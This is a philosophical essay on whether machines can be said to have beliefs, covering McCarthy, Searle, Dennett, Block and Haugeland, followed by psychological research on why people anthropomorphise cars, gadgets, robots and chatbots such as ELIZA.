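Searle criticised John McCarthy for saying that thermostats can have beliefs, but McCarthy's *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) had already given conditions for such claims. McCarthy wrote that ascribing a mental quality to a machine is legitimate when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. A legitimate ascription may not be worth making, but it is useful when it helps us understand the machine's structure, explain or predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it.

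McCarthy thought that ascribing mental qualities to a program could help even someone who had its complete text. That person usually can't observe the program's state at a given moment, and simulating the program might be a billion times too slow. Suppose a computer that many people share refuses to run one user's job. Perhaps it believes that he has just had a turn, or that he has used up his quota. A technician can often test these guesses while knowing little about how the system works.

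McCarthy also wanted to limit which beliefs people could ascribe. He wrote *B(s, p)* for the statement that a machine in state *s* believes the sentence *p*. The sentence is part of the description, and the machine doesn't have to contain it. Anyone can invent a scheme *B* that matches states to sentences, so McCarthy listed criteria for judging a whole scheme. The beliefs should include some obvious consequences of one another and be as consistent as possible. They should change for good reason, such as something the machine observes. If the scheme includes goals, the machine should do what it believes will achieve them.

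He preferred schemes that explain the machine's behaviour with fewer beliefs, so he would ascribe no beliefs to a stone that never changes or does anything, or to Dennett's lectern.

McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the setting, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too hot, too cold or OK, and one goal, that the room be OK. He ascribed to it no beliefs about whether the heat is on, who won the battle of Waterloo, or its own beliefs.

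Searle made fun of this in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024). He says that he once asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and that McCarthy named the same three. Searle told the story as an example of exaggerated claims about computers, but McCarthy was only repeating his published account.

McCarthy admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he was partly trying to provoke people who thought all such talk was sloppy. But he claimed that it has a small advantage, because the same three beliefs describe all thermostats, even though they can measure temperature in different ways.

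It is less clear that McCarthy's ascription of a belief to the thermostat meets his own condition for legitimacy, which is that it must express the same information about a machine as about a person. If a woman believes that the room is too cold, we can infer that she has some idea of cold and could also find her soup too cold. McCarthy conceded that the thermostat need not understand the concept "too cold", so we learn less about it from the ascription than we would about her. In both cases we can still infer something about the temperature and about what the woman or the thermostat is likely to do next, and McCarthy presumably meant that this was enough.

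### Searle's objection that minds would be everywhere

Searle thought that if the thermostat literally had beliefs, then by McCarthy's reasoning so did most of the other machines in the room, including the telephone, the tape recorder and the light switch. "For now the mind is everywhere," he wrote. He wanted a theory of how minds differ from thermostats and livers, and he argued that strong AI could not provide one if McCarthy was right.

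McCarthy's criteria are stricter than this suggests. He noted that cars are more complicated than thermostats, yet it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to them. He suspected the same was true of a computer's basic hardware without its program. A light switch doesn't detect anything about the room or act to keep it in a particular condition, so we can describe everything the switch does without ascribing beliefs to it.

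McCarthy could also deny that having a belief is enough for having a mind. He preferred to ascribe mental qualities one at a time, and he refused to discuss the objection that a machine has no mental qualities unless it can also do some further thing. On this view, a thermostat could have three beliefs and nothing else that people associate with minds. This makes his claim easier to accept, but it doesn't answer Searle's question, because we still don't know which qualities a system needs to have a mind.

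Dennett came closer to an answer when he pointed out that someone could connect the thermostat's control mechanism to other equipment and use it to regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. The meaning of its states depends on where people install it, as with the coin detector that went to Panama. If it believes anything, it believes only that something is too high or too low.

Dennett then imagined engineers improving the thermostat. They give it an eye that can recognise people shivering, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also chooses its own fuel, buys from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition gives its internal states more connections with the world and with one another, so it could do fewer other jobs without being reorganised. Eventually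 those states can be interpreted in practically only one way, and Dennett was willing to say that the device then has beliefs about heat and about the room it heats.

Dennett's theory distinguishes people from thermostats by a very wide margin, so Searle was wrong if he thought that a theory allowing a thermostat beliefs could not do so. But Dennett's difference is one of degree, and Searle wanted a difference in kind. Searle could put the man from the Chinese Room inside Dennett's improved thermostat and say that the man still doesn't know what any of its symbols mean. Dennett's example doesn't rebut that argument, although it shows what a theory of degrees would measure.

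### The driver's mistake by Dennett's own rule

The angry driver treats his broken-down car as an opponent, when he needs to think like a repairman and check the battery. According to Dennett, malfunctions can be predicted only from the physical stance, unless the makers designed the machine to fail after a certain time.

The driver also follows the four steps badly. He supposes that the car is rational, that it knows he has to be at work by nine, and that it wants to make him late. It follows that the car won't start. But he chose this belief and this desire after the car had failed, to fit the one thing it was doing, just as we did with the lectern. By Dennett's rules, these aren't a belief and a desire the car ought to have, because it has received no information about his job and making him late serves no purpose it was built for.

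If the driver seriously thought the car wanted to make him late, he could test the idea by charging the battery. The car would start if a flat battery was its only problem, but a charged battery would give it no reason to start if it wanted to make him late.

The driver also ascribes spite to the car, which is more than the method requires. Dennett left human weaknesses out of his innocent anthropomorphism, and McCarthy thought that intelligent behaviour doesn't require love or hate. So neither would defend the driver, though both defended ascribing beliefs to machines.

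Mental terms can sometimes help with a broken machine. When McCarthy's house became too hot upstairs, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. In fact, the downstairs controller was trying to shut off the flow and couldn't, because a valve had stuck. Thinking about beliefs gave him places to look, but he had to think about the valve physically to explain the fault and get it repaired.

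A modern driver might similarly say that his car won't start because its security system doesn't "recognise" his key. This description gives him a reason to try the spare. It is useful because part of the car can still tell one key from another. Saying that the car hates him wouldn't help him work out which part to check.

Having to give up the intentional stance also doesn't show that a system has no mind. Dennett said that we sometimes give it up with people, for example when a patient's behaviour is so disordered that an attendant manages him by his known patterns of response. The driver's claim that the car wants to make people late fails for a stronger reason, which is that it doesn't help predict the car's behaviour even when the car is working.

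The chess player doesn't make the mistakes that make the driver look foolish, and this greatly weakens the comparison between them. She ascribes a desire to win to the program before she sees its moves, and this helps her predict them. Her ascription could still be false, as Searle would say it is, but he would need his argument about programs to show this, not the comparison with the driver.

She can make them even if the program never breaks down. McCarthy thought that Dennett had credited the chess programs of the time with too much, since their beliefs were almost all about particular positions and they had hardly any general ideas about chess. Suppose the program in the endgame moves its rook to c8. Because the player assumes that her opponent is rational, she may suspect a trap and not take the rook with her knight. Like the driver, she would be inventing a purpose to explain a failure.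 The program has not looked far enough ahead, and she could have won the rook.

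## Whether knowing the mechanism shows the ascription to be false

If the chess player read the program, she would learn that moving the rook to c8 was a blunder, not a trap. Searle thought that once we know a formal program accounts for a machine's behaviour, we no longer have any reason to think the machine has a mind, let alone that it planned a trap.

Searle argued this in response to what he called the combination reply. Its supporters imagine a robot with a brain-shaped computer in its skull. The computer simulates every synapse of a human brain, and nobody can tell the robot's behaviour from a person's. They say we would surely have to ascribe intentionality to the whole system.

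Searle agreed that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to ascribe a mind to the robot, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He thought the simulated synapses were irrelevant, because we would be judging by the robot's looks and behaviour. We would assume that mental states like ours caused the behaviour and that something inside could produce such states. Searle said that if we then found the man from the Chinese Room inside, working the robot by his rules, we would regard it as "an ingenious mechanical dummy" and would no longer have any reason to ascribe a mind to it.

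### The defeat principle

Philosophers call a fact that removes the support for a belief a defeater, so we can call Searle's rule the defeat principle. His argument has four steps:

1. We ascribe a mind to the robot only because a mind would explain its behaviour.
2. The robot's program explains the same behaviour without mentioning a mind.
3. If an explanation without a mind accounts for all the behaviour, we no longer have a reason to ascribe one.
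4. So we no longer have a reason to ascribe a mind to the robot.

The angry driver seems to follow the same rule. His only evidence that the car wanted to thwart him was that it wouldn't start. When he finds that the battery is flat, he can fully explain the failure without supposing that the car is malicious.

But losing a reason to believe something does not show that it is false. A woman who sees a wet street may conclude that it has rained. If she then learns that a cleaning lorry has just passed, she loses her evidence, but it may still have rained. Searle called the hypothesis that the robot has a mind "unwarranted and unnecessary", which is weaker than calling it false. To show that the robot has no mind, he still needs his argument that no program is sufficient for a mind.

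Step 2 is also open to doubt, because knowing that a machine runs a program is different from being able to explain what it does. McCarthy's technician may have the complete text of a program and still need to ask what it "believes" about a user's quota. Searle could answer that an explanation in terms of the program exists, whether or not anyone can follow it. But human behavior presumably has an explanation in terms of neurons in the same sense, which is a problem for step 3.

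### Rival explanations and explanations at different levels

Suppose a man rings a friend, gets no answer and concludes that she is avoiding him. If he learns that her phone was flat, he should drop the idea, because the flat phone is a rival explanation. But if a neurologist traces the nerve impulses that made her thumb reject the call, he has no reason to drop the idea, because the impulses are part of how she avoided him.

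The flat battery likewise competes with the car's malice as an explanation. The chess program's code competes with some of the player's ascriptions, but not obviously with all of them. It rules out the trap, because the program doesn't look far enough ahead to plan one. But the code also contains the scoring rule that leads the program to protect its rook, and the player may see no conflict between this rule and saying that the program wants to keep the rook.

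In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) accepted that when predictions conflict, those from the physical stance override those from the design stance, which in turn override those from the intentional stance. The overriding predictions usually require an unbearable amount of calculation. On his view, then, knowing the mechanism can correct an ascription that predicts the wrong behaviour, but the existence of a mechanism doesn't by itself refute an ascription.

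Searle could object that this assumes what is in dispute, because we already know that the woman has wants, but nobody has shown that the scoring rule is how the program *wants* anything. That is fair, but it means that we cannot tell from the mechanical explanation alone whether the program wants anything.

### Neurons and the causal powers of brains

If step 3 held for every mechanism, it would defeat ascriptions to people too. Neuroscientists might one day explain each movement of a woman's body by the activity of her neurons, without mentioning her beliefs. By the defeat principle, they would then have no reason to think she had any.

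Searle did not accept this, but he also did not think that running a program rules out a mind. He held that human beings run any number of programs and can think. What matters to him is whether a machine has anything beyond its program. He argued that a program's only causal power is to produce its own next stage when the machine is running, while brains produce perception, understanding and other intentional states through their chemical and physical structure. In his view, an explanation that mentions neurons therefore mentions what causes beliefs.

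Searle defended ascribing mental states to apes, monkeys and dogs in the same way. We can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and we can see that their eyes, noses and skin are made of much the same stuff as ours. He would make similar assumptions about the robot until he learned that a program produced its behaviour and that the properties of its material made no difference.

Searle's answer restricts the defeat principle so that it does not apply to people. A complete mechanical explanation now defeats the ascription only if the mechanism lacks the right causal powers. But the robot also has a physical mechanism, with currents and motors as well as a program, and Searle allowed that materials unlike ours might produce a mind. So we would need a way to tell which mechanisms have the right powers.

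A thought experiment in Searle's *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, which Dennett quotes at length in his review, shows how hard this would be. Your brain is failing, and doctors replace it bit by bit with silicon chips. Your mental life might continue as before. Or your behaviour might stay normal while your experience shrinks to nothing, and as it shrinks you hear your own voice saying, outside your control, that you see a red object. Or your mind might remain intact while your body becomes paralysed.

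Searle used the case of shrinking experience to illustrate chips that reproduce the brain's behaviour but not its power to cause consciousness. Dennett replied that the chips might instead be producing a new consciousness that uses your name and memories but isn't you. The doctors could never tell this from the case in which you survive, and you could neither settle the question from the inside nor report what you found.

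Searle could accept this. But if examining the chips would never show whether they produce a mind, examining the robot's computer would not show that the robot lacks one.

### Martians who see only particles

Dennett also faced the opposite objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who asked him to suppose there were Martians so intelligent that people were as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. The Martians could predict everything we do from physics, without mentioning beliefs. If having beliefs depends on the usefulness of the intentional stance, do we lack beliefs from their point of view?

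Dennett answered that the Martians would be missing a real, objective pattern. Where we see a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors, they see particles, and they correctly predict how his fingers and vocal cords will move. But he could have placed the order with countless other movements, or someone else could have placed it, and the effect on the market would have been the same. Dennett compared Martians who don't see this to someone who knows every detail of one spark plug but doesn't realise that quite different devices would do the same job in the engine.

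He then imagined a contest in which an Earthling and a Martian overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone. They hear that her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and they hear her tell her husband to pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after an enormous calculation that includes the car slowing at a junction five miles away to avoid a collision. The Earthling's success would look like magic to the Martian, because the Earthling knew nothing about the junction.

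Dennett noticed a flaw in his own story. The Martian competes with the Earthling, and so treats him as a rational opponent. He concluded that beings who predict and communicate have to take the intentional stance toward themselves, so the Martians must at least have the concept of belief.

The example is a good answer to Nozick. A full account of one sequence of movements doesn't by itself show which other sequences would have had the same result. The example also counts against step 3, because someone can explain everything that happened in terms of particles and still have something to learn from talk of beliefs. But the engine has a real pattern too, and spark plugs don't believe anything. Searle can agree that talk of beliefs lets us group people's movements usefully and still hold that something further makes it true that people have beliefs.

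### What makes a pattern real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett tried to say what such patterns are by printing six small frames, labelled A to F. Each has ten rows of ninety dots. In every row, a program printed ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, so that the rows together form five black squares. He called this pattern "bar code". The program also added noise, meaning dots of the wrong colour, in a different amount for each frame, except that A and C had the same amount.

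The simplest way to send someone a frame is what Dennett called the bit map, which gives the colour of every dot and takes 900 bits. Frame D has 1% noise, so a shorter message can describe the bars and list the wrong dots. Identifying a dot takes ten bits, so listing nine errors takes about 90. Frame B has 10% noise, and listing its errors in the same way would take as many bits as the bit map, but a better code still saves space. If each dot has an independent chance *p* of being wrong, the best code needs on average about 900 × H(*p*) bits for the errors, where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

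| Frame | Noise | Average number of wrong dots | Bits needed for the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 9 | 73 |
| B | 10% | 90 | 422 |
| A and C | 25% | 225 | 730 |
| E | 33% | 297 | 823 |
| F | 50% | 450 | 900 |

The message also needs a few bits to describe the bars, so for frame F it is slightly longer than the bit map. The same program produced F, but nobody looking at it could distinguish it from the output of a purely random process.

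Dennett took his criterion from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random if no description of it is much shorter than the series itself. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it." People see the bars because their eyes are good at detecting edges. If someone converted frame B into a string of hexadecimal digits, people would probably not see the pattern, but it would still be there.

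He also ruled out sending the single letter "F" and claiming to have described the whole frame. A system that gave every possible frame its own name would need names as long as the bit map, so it would not shorten the description.

The criterion allows more than one real pattern in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones bets on the next dot using the bars in frame E and accepts that he will often be wrong. Brown has found some order in what Jones calls noise, so he is wrong only 5% of the time, but he has to work much harder for each prediction. Both can get rich, and Dennett thought Jones could fairly cite his winnings as evidence that his pattern is not an illusion.

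On Dennett's view, beliefs are real because describing people by what they believe and want saves an enormous amount of calculation, though it introduces some errors. We can predict that a man will duck when someone throws a brick at him without following the light to his eyes and the signals to his muscles. But the behaviour of the tides and of Searle's carburettor can also be described in a compressed form, so compressibility shows at most that a pattern exists. Dennett needs his further claim that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than having a pattern of behaviour best described in terms of them.

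### A chess player made of dots

Dennett's next example has a mechanism that everyone can know completely. The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life takes place on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. At every tick, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, turns or stays on if exactly three are, and turns or stays off otherwise. This rule determines everything that happens, so anyone who applies it carefully can predict the game perfectly.

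Some groups of cells hold together as they change. A "glider" of five cells moves diagonally across the grid, and an "eater" can destroy a glider in four ticks. Mathematicians have proved that gliders and eaters can in principle form a universal Turing machine, a computer able to run any program. William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing version would need about ten trillion cells. The screen would be three kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide.

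Such a computer could play chess. Predicting its next move from the rule alone would require updating trillions of cells hundreds of thousands of times. Someone who recognised it as a chess player could instead work out a good move and predict that, although she would be wrong if the program played badly or stray debris hit the machine.

This is Dennett's best case against the defeat principle. The observer knows the whole mechanism before she starts and still has reason to describe the dots as a chess player trying to give checkmate. Searle could say that this description is only convenient and that the dots want nothing, but he can't say that knowing the rule makes it redundant.

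Searle and Dennett also disagree about the causal power of symbols. Searle held that symbols have none beyond producing the next stage of a program. In a footnote, Dennett argued that finding a predictive pattern of this kind is finding a causal power. His example was a restaurant sign reading "Free Lunch", which will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. Changing what the sign means makes more difference than changing its colour. Searle would agree about the sign, because its readers understand it. The question is whether a machine's symbols can have such effects when nobody inside understands them.

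### Block's look-up machine

Block presents the hardest case for Dennett in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, where he tries to show that a machine could behave just like an intelligent being and have no intelligence. His machine takes part in typed conversations of up to an hour. English has a finite number of words, so only a finite number of conversations can fit into an hour. Programmers record every conversation in which the machine's side makes sense, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

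When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the person replies, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. It can answer anything sensibly, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it.

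Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. He claimed only that some ways of producing behaviour, such as looking up recorded answers, rule intelligence out. He allowed that Martians whose minds worked on quite different principles from ours could still be intelligent.

Block compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly, but his play is no evidence of his intelligence once we know he is copying. This supports Searle's idea that learning about a mechanism can defeat an ascription, but not his view that finding a program always does. Block thought a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could have its own intelligence, even though people had built it. So what someone finds inside a machine, including a language model,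 might count for or against ascribing intelligence to it.

Dennett held that reliable predictability is all there is to being a believer. By that standard, the look-up machine seems to be a believer, since a visitor could predict its replies by ascribing Aunt Bertha's beliefs to it. An interpretivist, someone who thinks that to have beliefs is to be well interpreted as having them, could consistently accept this result, but would then be ascribing beliefs to a machine that only finds the next line on a tape.

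A better answer is that no such look-up machine could exist, an objection Block himself considered. He took an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences and supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation of a hundred sentences could then go 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. Dennett had pointed out that a small increase in what a system must handle tends to multiply its internal complexity, and he inferred that the brain must represent things compactly. On this view, a real system that talks like a person can't be a look-up table, so its behaviour is good evidence about what is inside it.

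Block replied that his machine need only be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He added that anyone who requires an intelligent system to avoid such an explosion of possibilities has already accepted his conclusion, because that requirement is about how the system works.

Interpretivists can still question whether their concept of belief has to cover every logically possible machine. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), McCarthy complained of a "Socratic inquisition" that demands a way to tell whether someone has a belief in any possible state of the world. He held that concepts such as belief have meaning only in approximate theories. He was not discussing Block's machine, but it is reasonable for an approximate theory to fail when applied to a table with more entries than the universe has particles. This reply seems to me the most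 convincing, though it is hard to reconcile with Dennett's claim that his account covers all there is to being a believer.

An interpretivist could also reply to Block by requiring more than a pattern in behaviour. Millhouse (2021) proposed asking how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern, and argued that a short program can compute the interpretation when the pattern is well instantiated. The look-up machine might fail such a test, because no part of its tape corresponds to one of Aunt Bertha's beliefs. But an interpretivist who adopts the test for this reason agrees with Block that a system's internal workings matter.

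Block's paper also describes a machine that calculates the path of every particle in your body and uses the results to make a robot behave exactly as you would. He thought this machine wasn't intelligent either. His verdict is less convincing here, because the calculation reproduces every step your brain takes to reach an answer, and nobody has written the answers down in advance.

### Instrumentalism, mild realism and full realism

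These disputes are partly about what kind of thing a belief is. Instrumentalists treat talk of beliefs as a tool for prediction, which can work well even if there are no beliefs. Full realists think a belief is a state that a person either has or lacks, regardless of how well anyone could interpret her. Dennett, a mild realist, thinks beliefs are objective but consist in a pattern that can be seen only from the intentional stance. Where the pattern breaks down, as in some cases of self-deception, there may be no fact about exactly what someone believes.

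Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity. Peter Smith objected that centres of gravity are useful fictions, while Fred Dretske objected that they are real. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett answered with his "lost sock center", the middle of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he had ever lost. It is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but no one has any use for it. Centres of gravity deserve to be taken seriously because they help us describe real forces, and Dennett thought beliefs do too, for a similar reason.

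Searle was a full realist about human beliefs but closer to an instrumentalist about the beliefs of thermostats and chess programs. The philosopher Jerry Fodor was also a full realist, but he took beliefs to be sentence-like structures in the brain, whereas Searle recognised only neural processes and consciousness there.

According to Dennett, Fodor thought the order in our behaviour was the blurred outline of a cleaner order inside the head, just as the program behind the frames started with perfect bars and then added noise. Dennett then made bars another way, by scattering black dots most thickly around five points in each row and repeatedly letting small groups of neighbouring dots take the colour of the majority. Fairly sharp edges appeared, although no step in the process contained perfect bars. Orderly behaviour therefore doesn't prove that the brain contains orderly sentences, though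 it doesn't rule them out.

Donald Davidson, whose view was close to Dennett's, compared two good interpretations of the same person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which use different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett went further, imagining two interpreters, Brown and Jones, who both usually predict a woman called Ella well. Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones doesn't. Dennett held that even if Brown turns out to be right, Jones may count this as one of the errors he expected to make, and there may be no deeper fact about which account described her real beliefs.

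A full realist will find this the hardest part of Dennett's view to accept. It is natural to think that Ella either intended to kill herself or didn't, and that she was in a position to know which. Dennett admitted that evidence from her last seconds would favour Brown, but he thought using it meant leaving the intentional stance for a more detailed one.

Richard Rorty was further from realism than Dennett and held that the pattern is only in the eyes of those who see it. Dennett objected that people can get rich by betting on what others will do, while astrologers get rich only by selling their predictions. Paul Churchland, an eliminative materialist, denied that there are beliefs and expected neuroscience to replace the concept with something better, though he agreed that ascribing beliefs has worked remarkably well so far.

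McCarthy's view is close to Dennett's, because he thought ascriptions of belief could be legitimate within approximate theories. Millhouse wanted a stronger realism and found it unclear how far Dennett was a realist at all. Block's paper doesn't settle what a belief is, but his view of intelligence is closer to full realism, because he holds that two systems can behave alike when only one of them is intelligent.

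### Haugeland's attempt to agree with both

In *Understanding*, Haugeland set out to agree with both Dennett and Searle about intentionality, which he said might seem impossible. He wanted to keep what seemed to him the most important insights of each, but he expected to disagree with both occasionally and to need some ideas that came from neither.

Haugeland seems to have taken Dennett's patterns more seriously than Dennett did. In *Back from the Drawing Board*, Dennett (1993) wrote that Haugeland saw him as contributing to ontology, the study of what exists, but that he himself was reluctant to draw such large conclusions.

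A compromise between Searle and Dennett would presumably keep Dennett's view that the patterns we describe in terms of belief are real, even when we know the mechanism behind them. It would also keep Searle's distinction between a system whose states mean something to it and one that only behaves as if they did. It would reject Searle's idea that knowing a machine's program is enough to expose it as a dummy, and Dennett's idea that being predictable is all there is to believing. The difficult part would be saying what else a believer needs without simply requiring a brain.

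## Why people see intentions in machines

The angry driver and the chess player both talk about what a machine wants. The second premise of the charge of anthropomorphism is that they do so for the same reason. This is a claim about people, so psychologists can test it without settling what it takes to have a belief. Searle explained why people talk this way by saying that tools extend our purposes and that behaviourism still influences us, but neither explanation fits a driver whose car has failed.

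Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed in *On seeing human* that three things determine how readily people anthropomorphise. The first is their knowledge of human beings, which is greater than their knowledge of almost anything else and comes to mind most easily when a thing looks or moves like a person. The second is the wish to explain, predict and control what happens around them, which psychologists call effectance motivation. The third is the wish for company.

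Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) reviewed the evidence in *Making Sense by Making Sentient* and found support for the roles of knowledge and company in anthropomorphism. Lonely people, for example, are more likely to see human traits in pets and gadgets, and when experimenters made people feel lonely, those people described their pets as more humanlike.

If the theory is right, the driver and a person talking to a chatbot could both be anthropomorphising, but for different reasons. The driver badly wants to know what his car will do. Someone who chats to a program every evening may want company, and its sentences remind her of a person's. Premise 2 is probably true if it means only that the same three factors apply to both cases. But they presumably also apply to dogs and other people, so this would tell us little about machines.

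### Moving shapes

The classic experiment on the subject used a short film rather than a machine. Heider and Simmel's *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944) describes the film, in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a circle move around a rectangle with a section that opens and closes like a door. Gordon and Hobbs (2017) recount that 114 women students at Smith College watched it in three groups. The first group was asked only to write down what happened, while the second was told to interpret the movements as the actions of persons.

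Most viewers told a connected story about people, such as two men fighting over a girl. According to UC San Diego's *Heider-Simmel Response Explorer*, 97% of descriptions of the large triangle portrayed it as aggressive or a bully, and 75% of descriptions of the circle portrayed it as frightened or timid. Some of the women were told to see the shapes as people, so the first group's accounts are better evidence of what people do unprompted.

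Very young children seem to do something similar. In *The Cognitive Bases of Anthropomorphism* (2015), Gabriella Airenti, a psychologist at the University of Turin, describes an experiment in which Gergely and Csibra showed one-year-olds a small yellow dot that went round an obstacle to reach a larger red dot. When the experimenters removed the obstacle and the yellow dot still took the long way round, the children were puzzled. Gergely and Csibra thought the children expected the dot to move efficiently towards a goal, without thinking it had a mind. Airenti replied that seeing a movement as a means to a goal already involves ascribing an intention.

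Of the three factors, knowledge explains the result best, because the shapes moved in ways people associate with chasing and fighting. Nothing in the film broke down, and the students had no stake in what the triangles did next. Even Heider and Simmel used a few anthropomorphic words when they described their film, because a geometrical description would have been "too complicated and too difficult to understand." Dennett gave much the same reason for taking patterns of belief seriously. But the shapes wanted nothing, so a description in terms of wants can be the easiest one available and still be false.

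### Machines that misbehave

Waytz and colleagues asked whether wanting to predict and control things makes people see minds in them. They began with computers that go wrong, citing a survey in which 79% of people said they scolded their computer when it didn't do what they wanted, and 73% said they cursed it.

In their first study, 49 students marked on a line how often their computer gave them trouble and how far it appeared to have a mind of its own. Another 63 did the same, but rated how far it seemed to behave as if it had beliefs and desires. In both groups, students with more troublesome computers tended to give higher ratings, with correlations of 0.52 for a mind of its own and 0.34 for beliefs and desires (1 would be a perfect correlation). This is the closest of their results to the case of the angry driver, but it doesn't show that the trouble caused the ratings. Students who knew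 little about computers might have had more trouble with them and also been more willing to describe them as having minds.

The second study dealt with this problem by describing the same gadgets in different ways. Thirty-two people read about 30 devices, including Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. Some read a predictable version, in which owners could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on top of them when they pressed snooze. Others read an unpredictable version, which said Clocky would do one or the other without mentioning control. Participants were told to take the questions literally and rated how much each gadget had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions. On a scale from 1 to 7, the unpredictable gadgets averaged 2.02 and the predictable ones 1.69.

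The difference was reliable, but both averages were close to "not at all". Unpredictability made people a little less sure that an alarm clock has no mind, without persuading many that it has one.

When the researchers asked 39 other people which kind of movement was more typical of a human, 62% chose predictable movement. This makes it less plausible that an erratic gadget reminds people of a person simply because they think of humans as unpredictable. However, the same 39 people were divided over which kind of behaviour in a device would remind them more of a human.

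Fifty-five visitors to a Chicago museum each typed ten yes-or-no questions to what they thought was the operating system of the robot Asimo. A computer picked the answers at random, giving some visitors five of each answer and others eight of one and two of the other. Visitors then rated the robot's mental qualities on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 1.87 when the answers were evenly split, 1.57 when most were yes, and 1.26 when most were no. In pairwise comparisons, only the difference between the evenly split and mostly-no groups was statistically reliable.

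In another study, 63 people watched six videos of a robot called R1 that stopped before the end of an action, such as taking dishes to a drawer. The researchers asked some of them to predict what R1 would do and paid them a dollar for each correct answer. These people gave R1 an average of 2.20 out of 7 for mental qualities, while those who only watched gave it 1.65. R1 behaved identically for both groups, so the difference must have come from the viewers. The payment may have made them want to predict R1's actions, as the researchers intended, but the prediction task alone may have been enough to make them think about what R1 was trying to do.

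Of the six studies, this last one comes closest to measuring the intentional stance toward robots. It falls short because the stance is a way of making predictions, and the questionnaire asked for opinions about R1's mind. A viewer could use the idea that R1 "wants" to tidy up to predict that it would put the dishes in the drawer, and then truthfully answer that it has no desires. To measure the stance, researchers would need to find out how people reached their predictions.

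### Saying it and believing it

Airenti thinks that a driver who accuses his car of thwarting him doesn't believe what he says. Nobody, she observes, would seriously describe a car as having bad intentions. She argues that the driver is upset when the car stops, and that people can express an emotion only by addressing someone. He therefore treats the car as a partner in a dialogue, begging it to start or insulting it when it won't, and gives it an imaginary mind for as long as the exchange lasts.

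In *The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction*, Airenti (2018) developed this into an alternative to the three-factor theory. Epley and his co-authors had treated a passing remark about a car and a firm belief in a humanlike god as weaker and stronger versions of the same thing. Airenti replied that the remark about the car doesn't express even a weak belief. It isn't a metaphor either, because the driver is trying to get the car moving, not to describe it. Similarly, people expect a door to cooperate by opening. When it sticks, they may curse it as though it were resisting them, but they treat it as an ordinary door again once it opens.

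Her account explains why the same person can switch so quickly. She borrows the psychologist Karl Bühler's example of a child who treats a piece of wood as a beloved baby and a moment later calmly throws it into the fire. *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution* reaches a similar conclusion about people who say that a car or computer "does it on purpose". They recognise that the object has stopped being a dependable mechanism, but they don't suppose that it hates them.

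Waytz and colleagues, by contrast, took the results of a brain-scanning study as a sign that talk of a gadget's mind may be more than a metaphor. They asked 23 people in a scanner how far each gadget had a mind of its own. The unpredictable gadgets again scored higher, by 2.73 to 1.58 on a scale from 1 to 5, and produced more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that is active when people think about others' minds.

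But the researchers acknowledged that the same area is also active when people process rewards or find that a prediction was wrong. They pointed out that it was active together with other areas involved in thinking about minds, which makes their interpretation more likely. Still, people can think about a mind without believing that it exists, as they presumably do when they read novels.

The low ratings in the other studies also fit Airenti's view. If she is right, the comparison with the angry driver has a problem, because it works only if he is mistaken. She accepts that addressing an object can briefly obscure what a person knows about it, so a defender of the comparison could say that the driver is briefly mistaken. But such a short lapse would be a poor model for a user who calmly maintains for weeks that a program has aims.

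### ELIZA and its users

In 1966, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in the role of a psychotherapist. It asked simple questions, such as one about the user's father, or turned the user's last words into a request to say more. According to Airenti, many of its users were students and researchers in Weizenbaum's laboratory who knew what kind of program it was. Weizenbaum was amazed that they talked to it at length and discussed their problems seriously, as if with a person. The tendency to read understanding into a program's replies later became known as the ELIZA effect.

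Airenti thinks the dialogue form was enough to make users ascribe mental states to ELIZA. She suggests that the program worked so well because there was nothing behind its questions and users supplied all the content. This is plausible, but the ELIZA story is an anecdote about how people behaved, with no comparison group and no measure of what they believed. People can confide in something without thinking it understands them, as they do when they write in a diary.

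Unlike the car, ELIZA attracted this treatment by working as designed. *LLMorphism* (Capraro, 2026), a theoretical paper, offers an explanation that fits ELIZA better than malfunction does, though it doesn't apply to the car. For most of history, only people could produce open-ended, meaningful language, so it made sense to assume a mind behind any fluent reply. Capraro argues that people now apply the same rule of thumb to chatbots.

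### Presenting a language model as a companion

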